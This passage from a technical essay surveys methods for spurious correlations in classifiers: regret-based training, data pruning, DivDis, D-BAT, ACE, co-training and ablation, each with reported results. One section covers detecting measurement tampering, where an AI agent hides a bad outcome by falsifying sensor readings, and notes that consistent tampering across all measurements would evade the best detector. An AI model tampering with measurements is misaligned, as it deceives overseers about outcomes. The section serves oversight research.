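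The proposed remedy uses *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most that any agent could get there. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of agent $\pi$ in level $\theta$, its regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. *Minimax regret* training instead minimises the agent's regret on the mix of levels where that regret is highest. In practice, a second program keeps selecting levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent always goes to the corner, that program will select mazes with the cheese somewhere else, even if they were rare at first.

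Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels. The proof is short when the agent can see the whole level. Some agent then does as well as possible in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0, and an agent within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level. Their experiments partly support this result. In grid mazes, existing regret-based methods produced the wrong goal less often than ordinary training did, but still produced it sometimes.

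Unlike reweighting, this method could work even if ordinary training never produced a counterexample, because the second program can choose any level that the simulator can build. The missing information comes from the reward function, which a designer has already written to reward reaching the cheese and not the corner. It therefore determines which goal is right even in mazes that no agent has seen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in such mazes, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases. The file of 1,000 photographs comes with no simulator and no function that can label a new picture.

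### A weak correlation can hide a tie

Spurious features are not always strongly correlated with the label. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trained a network to classify photographs of celebrities as men or women. In one version, half the men wore glasses and none of the women did:

| | Glasses | No glasses |
|---|---|---|
| **Man** | 2,500 | 2,500 |
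| **Woman** | 0 | 5,000 |

The Pearson coefficient between being a man and wearing glasses is only about 0.58 here. In a second version, 10% of the men wore glasses, which would lower the coefficient to about 0.23 if the classes were the same size. Yet in both versions the network did much worse on women with glasses than a network trained on photographs without any glasses did.

The data did not prevent this because the cell for women with glasses is empty. The 2,500 counterexamples, men without glasses, rule out "man if glasses" but not "man if the face is a man's or there are glasses". That second rule differs from the intended one only on women with glasses. A weak correlation between two features can therefore leave two rules that agree on every training example, as "cow" and "cow or grass" did when the only counterexamples were cows on sand.

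The problem is also hard to detect. Held-out photographs from the same source would not reveal it, because they would contain no women with glasses. Methods that look for examples the network learns unusually quickly failed too, because the men with glasses were spread evenly from the easiest photographs to the hardest.

Mulchandani and Kim found that a few difficult training examples cause most of a model's reliance on a spurious feature. In one experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. They removed all training examples with negation words, then added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. They then tested the model on pairs that contained "never" but were not contradictions.

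| Where "never" appeared in training | Accuracy in the worst test group |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.42% |
| In the 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| In the 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

These 100 examples were about 0.05% of the training set. A shortcut can remove a large error on a hard example, but it helps little on one that the model can already classify. Using "never" also caused no errors elsewhere in training, because no other kind of example contained the word.

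The proposed remedy is to delete the hardest examples before training. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, whereas removing the easiest 97% did not help. Removing the hardest photographs from each class also worked and did not require knowing who wore glasses.

Deleting photographs cannot fill the empty cell, so the remaining data still fit both rules. The deletions changed which rule the network learned, but they gave no evidence about which one the designer wanted. They helped because the designer wanted the network to ignore glasses.

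Pruning the hardest examples can also bring the correlation closer to perfect. In data like Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is strong, those examples are mostly counterexamples. For such data, Mulchandani and Kim use records of which images contain the spurious feature, and delete only the hard examples among those images. With these records, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.81% to 90.93%.

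## Methods for the complete case, and the extra information they use

Several methods are designed for data in which two features are perfectly correlated. Most of them add unlabelled photographs that break the correlation, such as one of a cow on a beach. They use these photographs to find more than one rule that fits the labels, and then need some way to choose one.

Unlabelled photographs cannot show which feature is spurious if the designers in world A and world B would have collected the same ones, because each photograph is then equally probable in both worlds. Someone who began at 19 to 1 in favour of animals is still at 19 to 1 after seeing a thousand unlabelled cows on sand. A method that gives the right answer in both worlds must therefore use some other information.

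### How DivDis finds two rules

DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate", is the method in which Lee and colleagues propose asking about a single cow in the desert. It trains one network with several *heads*, which share everything except the last layer and each give their own answer. The first stage of training has three aims:

- Each head should fit the training labels.
- Any two heads should give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled photographs.
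- Each head should answer 1 about as often as the designer expects, usually as often as in the training labels.

The second aim uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

$$I = \sum_{y_1, y_2} p(y_1, y_2) \log_2 \frac{p(y_1, y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}.$$

Here $p(y_1, y_2)$ is the share of unlabelled photographs on which the first head answers $y_1$ and the second answers $y_2$. The value is 0 if the answers are independent, and 1 bit if each head answers 1 half the time and either answer determines the other. Training adds this value to the error as a penalty.

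Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and ground. The penalty for some pairs of heads is then:

| The two heads | Disagree on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "1 if cow" | 0% | 1 bit |
| "1 if cow" and "1 if grass" | 50% | 0 |
| "1 if both" and "1 if either" | 50% | 0.12 bits |
| "1 if cow" and its exact opposite | 100% | 1 bit |

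The last row shows why DivDis does not reward disagreement alone. Lee and colleagues point out that a head could contradict another on every unlabelled input while relying on the same feature. To fit the training labels as well, it would need some way to tell the training inputs from the unlabelled ones, such as a difference in lighting. The third aim also counts against the pair in the third row, because "1 if both" outputs 1 on only a quarter of these photographs and "1 if either" on three quarters.

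In the second stage, DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that is most accurate on them. With one animal head and one ground head, the top photographs would show cows on sand and camels on grass, and one accurate label would be enough to choose between the heads. But that label would not show that either head had learned the right rule. If the designer wanted a label of 1 for any photograph with a cow or grass, a cow on sand labelled 1 would select the animal head, which would wrongly label camels on grass 0.

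Labelling photographs at random is less efficient, because labelling a cow on grass does not distinguish between the heads. At a mix rate of 0.5, five random labels have a more than 95% chance of including a conflict input. At a mix rate of 0.1, reaching that chance takes 29 labels. Lee and colleagues tested both approaches on images that join a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. One label was enough when they chose the image by disagreement, while random labelling worked with 32 labels.

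### Four labels against 128

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the complete version of Waterbirds and on four tasks made from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In each CelebA task, they removed every training photograph in which two attributes disagreed. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations. Group DRO is an established method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest error.

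| Intended feature / competing feature | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird / background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth / lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive / smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair / high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up / big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

On Waterbirds, standard training did far worse than guessing because the network had learned the background. Training two networks separately and using labels to pick the better one reached only 36.0%. Presumably both had learned the background, so choosing between them made little difference. In the wavy-hair task, DivDis did worse than standard training. The network may already have been biased towards hair, in which case making the heads differ would have helped little.

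Lee and colleagues also report that DivDis with 4 labels from the target data, where the two features do not always agree, outperformed two other methods with 128 labels. One of those methods added mismatched images to the training data. The other trained on the matched images and then retrained only the last layer on a small set balanced across the four groups.

This comparison counts only labels, but DivDis also trained on a collection of unlabelled target images that the other two methods did not use. It used labels only to choose between two trained heads, whereas the other methods used them to train the network to rely on the bird. The result is useful for a designer who has plenty of unlabelled images and finds labels expensive, but it does not mean that DivDis needs less information overall.

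Preparing the unlabelled images can also require extra information. Lee and colleagues applied DivDis to a set of chest X-rays in which drains often accompany collapsed lungs. They chose the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which required a record of which X-rays had one. The area under the ROC curve for patients without drains rose from 0.717 to 0.737, a modest gain given how useful that information is.

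### How often should the rules disagree?

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, start from the same difficulty: the training data alone do not always show whether a feature is spurious. Their method, D-BAT, trains one model in the usual way. It then trains a second model to fit the labels and to disagree with the first on the unlabelled inputs. The penalty on each such input is

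$$-\log\big(p_1(1)\,p_2(0) + p_1(0)\,p_2(1)\big),$$

where $p_1(1)$ is the probability that the first model gives to label 1, and so on. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models disagree if each draws its answer independently.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. In that case, colour and shape both match the label throughout training, the first model follows colour, and the unlabelled inputs are all conflict inputs. The best second model then follows shape. The proof depends on the first model following a single feature. If the first model instead output 1 only when both features indicated 1, a second model could disagree with it on every conflict input by outputting 1 when either feature did, and neither model would follow colour alone or shape alone.

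In one experiment, each handwritten digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. Standard training reached 12.3% accuracy, little better than guessing among ten digits, while D-BAT reached 90.2%. On images joining a digit to a car or truck, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%. When the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things instead of vehicles, it reached 58.0%. These figures are for the better of the two models, selected by validation accuracy. Under complete correlation, validation labels can identify the better model only if they cover some conflict inputs.

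D-BAT and DivDis each build in a belief about the unlabelled inputs. The animal rule and the ground rule disagree on exactly a share $r$ of them, the mix rate. D-BAT's penalty is as low as possible for that pair only if $r$ is 1. For DivDis, if cows and camels are equally common and so are grass and sand, the mutual information between the two correct rules is:

| Mix rate | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
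|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 1 |

At any mix rate other than 0.5, training can reduce the penalty by moving the heads away from the correct rules. The best mix rate depends on how common each feature is. If 90% of the photographs show cows and 90% show grass, the two features are independent at a mix rate of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$.

ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, replaces these fixed beliefs with one that the user sets: a lower bound on the mix rate. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled photographs and the bound is 0.1. ACE then works roughly as follows:

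1. Both heads learn to fit the training labels.
2. For each unlabelled photograph, ACE calculates the probability that the first head answers 1 and the second 0. If the heads give label 1 probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, this is $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. It does the same for the opposite pair of answers.
3. It picks the 50 photographs with the highest probability of each kind of disagreement.
4. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those 100 photographs, and leaves the other 900 alone.
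5. It repeats the selection as the heads change.

Small accidental differences between the heads can therefore grow into two distinct rules. The heads can agree on cows on grass, where D-BAT would train them to disagree.

Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules gets the lowest possible value of this loss exactly when the lower bound is true for both kinds of disagreement. If only 20 photographs show camels on grass but ACE requires 50, rules can meet the requirement only by wrongly putting at least 30 others in that group, so the correct rules are penalised. Even when the bound is true, other pairs of rules may get the same lowest value. With a bound of 0.1 and a true mix rate of 1, for example, heads can reach it while disagreeing on only a tenth of the photographs.

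The experiments fit this account fairly well. Daniels and colleagues trained each method on six datasets with complete correlation and varied the mix rate of the unlabelled inputs from 0.1 to 1.0.

| Method | Assumption about the features on unlabelled inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | They always disagree | Its best results came at 1.0, but its median accuracy was low throughout |
| DivDis | They are independent | Its best results came at 0.5 |
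| ACE, bound 0.1 | They disagree on at least 10% | Beat the other methods at 0.1, but lost accuracy as the mix rate rose |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | They disagree on at least 50% | Beat the other methods at 0.5 and above, but did poorly below |

Daniels and colleagues suggest setting the bound without labels by trying several values and taking the highest one before the loss on held-out data rises sharply. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate signal on more realistic images. But they chose the cut-off using knowledge of the true mix rates, and they call it somewhat ad hoc.

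The scores average a method's accuracy on both features, and Daniels and colleagues used test labels to decide which head to match with which feature. The experiment therefore measures how well each method finds the candidate rules, not whether it can tell which rule the designer wants. Aligned AI, a company where two of the paper's authors work, partly funded the research, and a patent on ACE is pending.

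### Faces with words on them

Aligned AI had earlier released a benchmark, HappyFaces, that tests only whether an algorithm can find both rules. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD". The unlabelled images contain all four combinations, and the algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word.

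Even the class names would not help much here. A designer who called the two classes "happy" and "sad" might want a program that recognises emotions or one that reads text.

The validation images contain the four combinations in equal numbers. Two copies of a classifier that reads the word would average 75%, scoring 100% on words and 50% on expressions, so an average of 75% is not evidence of success. The benchmark measures the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90%, and average performance at mix rates from 0 to 30%. The best result reported at its release was 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%. Lower mix rates are harder because they give an algorithm fewer conflict inputs to learn from.

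Suppose a program sorts the unlabelled images into four clusters. Two clusters resemble the labelled images, so their labels are clear. The other two, smiling faces with "SAD" and unsmiling faces with "HAPPY", could each get either label. That leaves four possible rules, as with the cows and camels. The program found these rules without any new labels, but it relied on a similarity measure that grouped the images by expression and word rather than by hair colour or age.

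The benchmark stops there. In the intended application, the algorithm would next show a person a smiling face with the word "SAD" and ask for its label. The answer would show which task the person has in mind, and therefore how to label every image of that kind.

### Diversity does not guarantee a good candidate

A label can select the right head only if some head has learned the right rule. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove that making the candidates differ does not ensure this. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning inputs unlike the training data.)

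Four unlabelled photographs are enough to illustrate their proof. Suppose the right answers are 1, 1, 1, 1, and a method finds these seven rules:

| Rule | Answers on the four photographs | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 50% |

Any two of these rules agree on at most half of the photographs, so the set is as diverse as the method requires, yet none of them is more accurate than random guessing. Benoit and colleagues prove that a set of $2n - 1$ such rules can exist for $n$ unlabelled inputs. The training labels do not exclude them, because a flexible network can fit the training data and still give any combination of answers on other inputs.

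DivDis and D-BAT often work with only two candidates, so something must make them favour sensible rules. Benoit and colleagues conclude that this is the network's inductive bias, which depends on its design and pretraining. They tested many networks, scoring each by the better of its two candidates. Replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no network was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of success, since the network that scored highest on ImageNet did badly in all of these tests.

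More candidates did not help on complete Waterbirds when each method used its second-best network. D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with two, three, four or five candidates, and DivDis's stayed between 48% and 52%. The DivDis figures are well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of network.

In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed only the unlabelled images. With one unlabelled collection, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple feed-forward network and 56.7% with a convolutional one. With another, the feed-forward network fell to 55.4% and the convolutional network rose to 77.0%. A designer therefore cannot choose the best network from the training data alone. Benoit and colleagues built the collections to produce this reversal, so the figures do not measure how often it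 would happen by chance.

Lee and colleagues joined four small pictures into each image, with all four predicting the label perfectly in training. When they trained DivDis with four heads, one head was 99.4% accurate for the handwritten digit. For the picture of an object, the most difficult of the four, the best head was only 53.4% accurate. If a designer had wanted the model to use the object, no label could have identified a good head for it, because no head had learned it well.

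Pretraining supplies information from other data, and that information can favour the wrong feature as easily as the right one. A network that has already learned to recognise animals can easily learn a rule based on the animal, but it would also tend to learn that rule in world B, where the designer wants it to use the ground. A pretrained language model can also follow instructions, such as the prompt that named the feature in the study of 37 text features.

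### Choosing without new labels

Lee and colleagues describe a way of choosing between two heads that uses no labels beyond the training set, so it might seem to refute the argument from identical data. They applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image on which a network's answer depends, to a training image that joined a digit to a vehicle. Both heads gave the same answer, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could pick the second head from this one image, using, as Lee and colleagues put it, "nothing beyond what was used during training".

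The person also used the knowledge that the vehicle was the intended feature. If the designer had wanted the digit instead, the images, labels and highlighted regions would all have been the same, but the person should have picked the other head. Lee and colleagues also suggest automating the comparison by using existing annotations that outline the object in each image. Those outlines would supply the same kind of information, as long as the designer wants the outlined object.

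Sometimes a known fact about the task can replace the person. Daniels and colleagues apply ACE to *measurement tampering*, in which an AI agent hides a bad outcome by interfering with the measurements. In the trusted training data, the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" are completely correlated. In the untrusted data, an agent may tamper, but only when the outcome is bad. So whenever the two rules disagree, the measurements look good and the outcome is bad, which means the rule that outputs "bad" must be the one about outcomes.

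The choice needs no new labels because it follows from an assumption about when agents tamper. The reasoning would fail if agents sometimes damaged the sensors after a good outcome. In tests on two datasets, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on the first and clearly beat two simple baselines on the second. The best method on both looked for individual measurements that contradicted each other, so it would have fewer contradictions to detect if an agent tampered with all the measurements consistently.

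*Co-training* uses two models that rely on different kinds of feature. Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (*Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, 2021) give one model only the edges in each image, so that it must rely on shape. The other processes only small patches at a time, so it relies on texture. Each model labels the unlabelled images it is most confident about, and both then train on the combined labels. After several rounds, an ordinary network trains on the resulting labels.

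With 100 labelled images for each of ten classes, this gave 74.25% accuracy, compared with 65.10% when the two models did not differ in this way. Jain and colleagues also report that co-training can steer models away from a spurious correlation if it does not hold in the unlabelled images.

DivDis keeps competing rules separate until someone chooses one, whereas co-training combines them in a single network. For an image of a cow on sand, the shape model might answer 1 and the texture model 0. Both answers can enter the shared training set, and the final network will probably follow whichever model is confident more often. The procedure therefore selects a feature, but it would select the same one in world B, so its success depends on whether the designer wants that feature.

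A designer could also remove an unwanted concept from a network's activations during training, which is called *ablation*. In the earlier account of a probe, the animal shifts the activations by $u$ or $-u$ and the ground by $v$ or $-v$. If these directions are perpendicular, the designer can replace each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

This deletes everything along $v$. The probe then gets the same input for a cow on sand as for a cow on grass, so a probe trained on the original labels will output 1 for both. Deleting $u$ instead would produce a rule that classifies by the ground, from the same photographs and labels.

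Choosing to delete $v$, the ground direction, assumes that the ground is the spurious feature, which the training data cannot show. Even finding $v$ takes extra data, because the difference between the two training classes is $2(u + v)$, which mixes animal and ground. Pictures of empty fields and empty beaches would help to separate them. If $u$ and $v$ are not perpendicular, deleting $v$ also removes part of the animal feature, and a network that is still training may learn to represent the ground in another direction.

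### Noticing an ambiguity and resolving it

A program can detect an ambiguity by finding two rules that fit the training data and an input on which they differ. To resolve the ambiguity, it must identify which rule the designer wants. The limit on detectors applies only to resolving the ambiguity, because a report that the labels fit both the animal and the ground is correct whichever rule the designer wants.

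Noticing the ambiguity therefore requires candidate rules and inputs, real or imagined, on which those rules disagree, but not knowledge of the designer's intention. It can fail if the network never learns one of the rules, or if nobody has or thinks of a conflicting input, such as a photograph of a cow on sand. It can also produce false leads. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features while still fitting the training labels.

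Detecting an ambiguity can be useful even before anyone resolves it. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four models on five classes of image and tested them on unfamiliar images. Ordinary groups often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, while groups trained with D-BAT mostly gave probabilities below 0.7. Accuracy on familiar classes was 91.2% with D-BAT, compared with 92% for ordinary groups. A designer could use such low confidence to decide when to send an image, such as a cow on sand, to a person for classification.

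Resolving the ambiguity requires a label, an instruction or a prior. The label for a cow on sand would differ between world A and world B, as would an accurate instruction, so a method that uses either can succeed in both worlds. A prior can come from pretraining, the choice of architecture or a belief about what people usually label. It is the same in both worlds, so it can favour the right rule in only one.

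None of these methods refutes the claim that the training data cannot show which feature is spurious. Each one adds information, though some of it is easy to overlook:

| Method | Extra information used to find the rules | Extra information used to choose | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Unlabelled conflict inputs | A few labels, or a person who knows the intended feature | The features are roughly independent on the unlabelled inputs, and one head has learned the right rule |
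| D-BAT | Unlabelled conflict inputs | Labels on some conflict inputs | The features nearly always disagree on the unlabelled inputs |
| ACE | Unlabelled conflict inputs and a lower bound on the mix rate | A few labels | The bound is true and not much too low |
| ACE for measurement tampering | Unlabelled cases, some with tampering | A rule about when agents tamper | Agents never tamper after a good outcome |
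| Co-training | Two chosen feature preferences and unlabelled inputs | The relative confidence of the two models | The intended feature is the one that wins |
| Pretraining | Other data | The network's preference, or an instruction | The preference matches the designer's, or the network follows the instruction |
| Ablation | Data that isolate the unwanted concept | The designer's decision to remove it | Removal leaves the intended feature intact |
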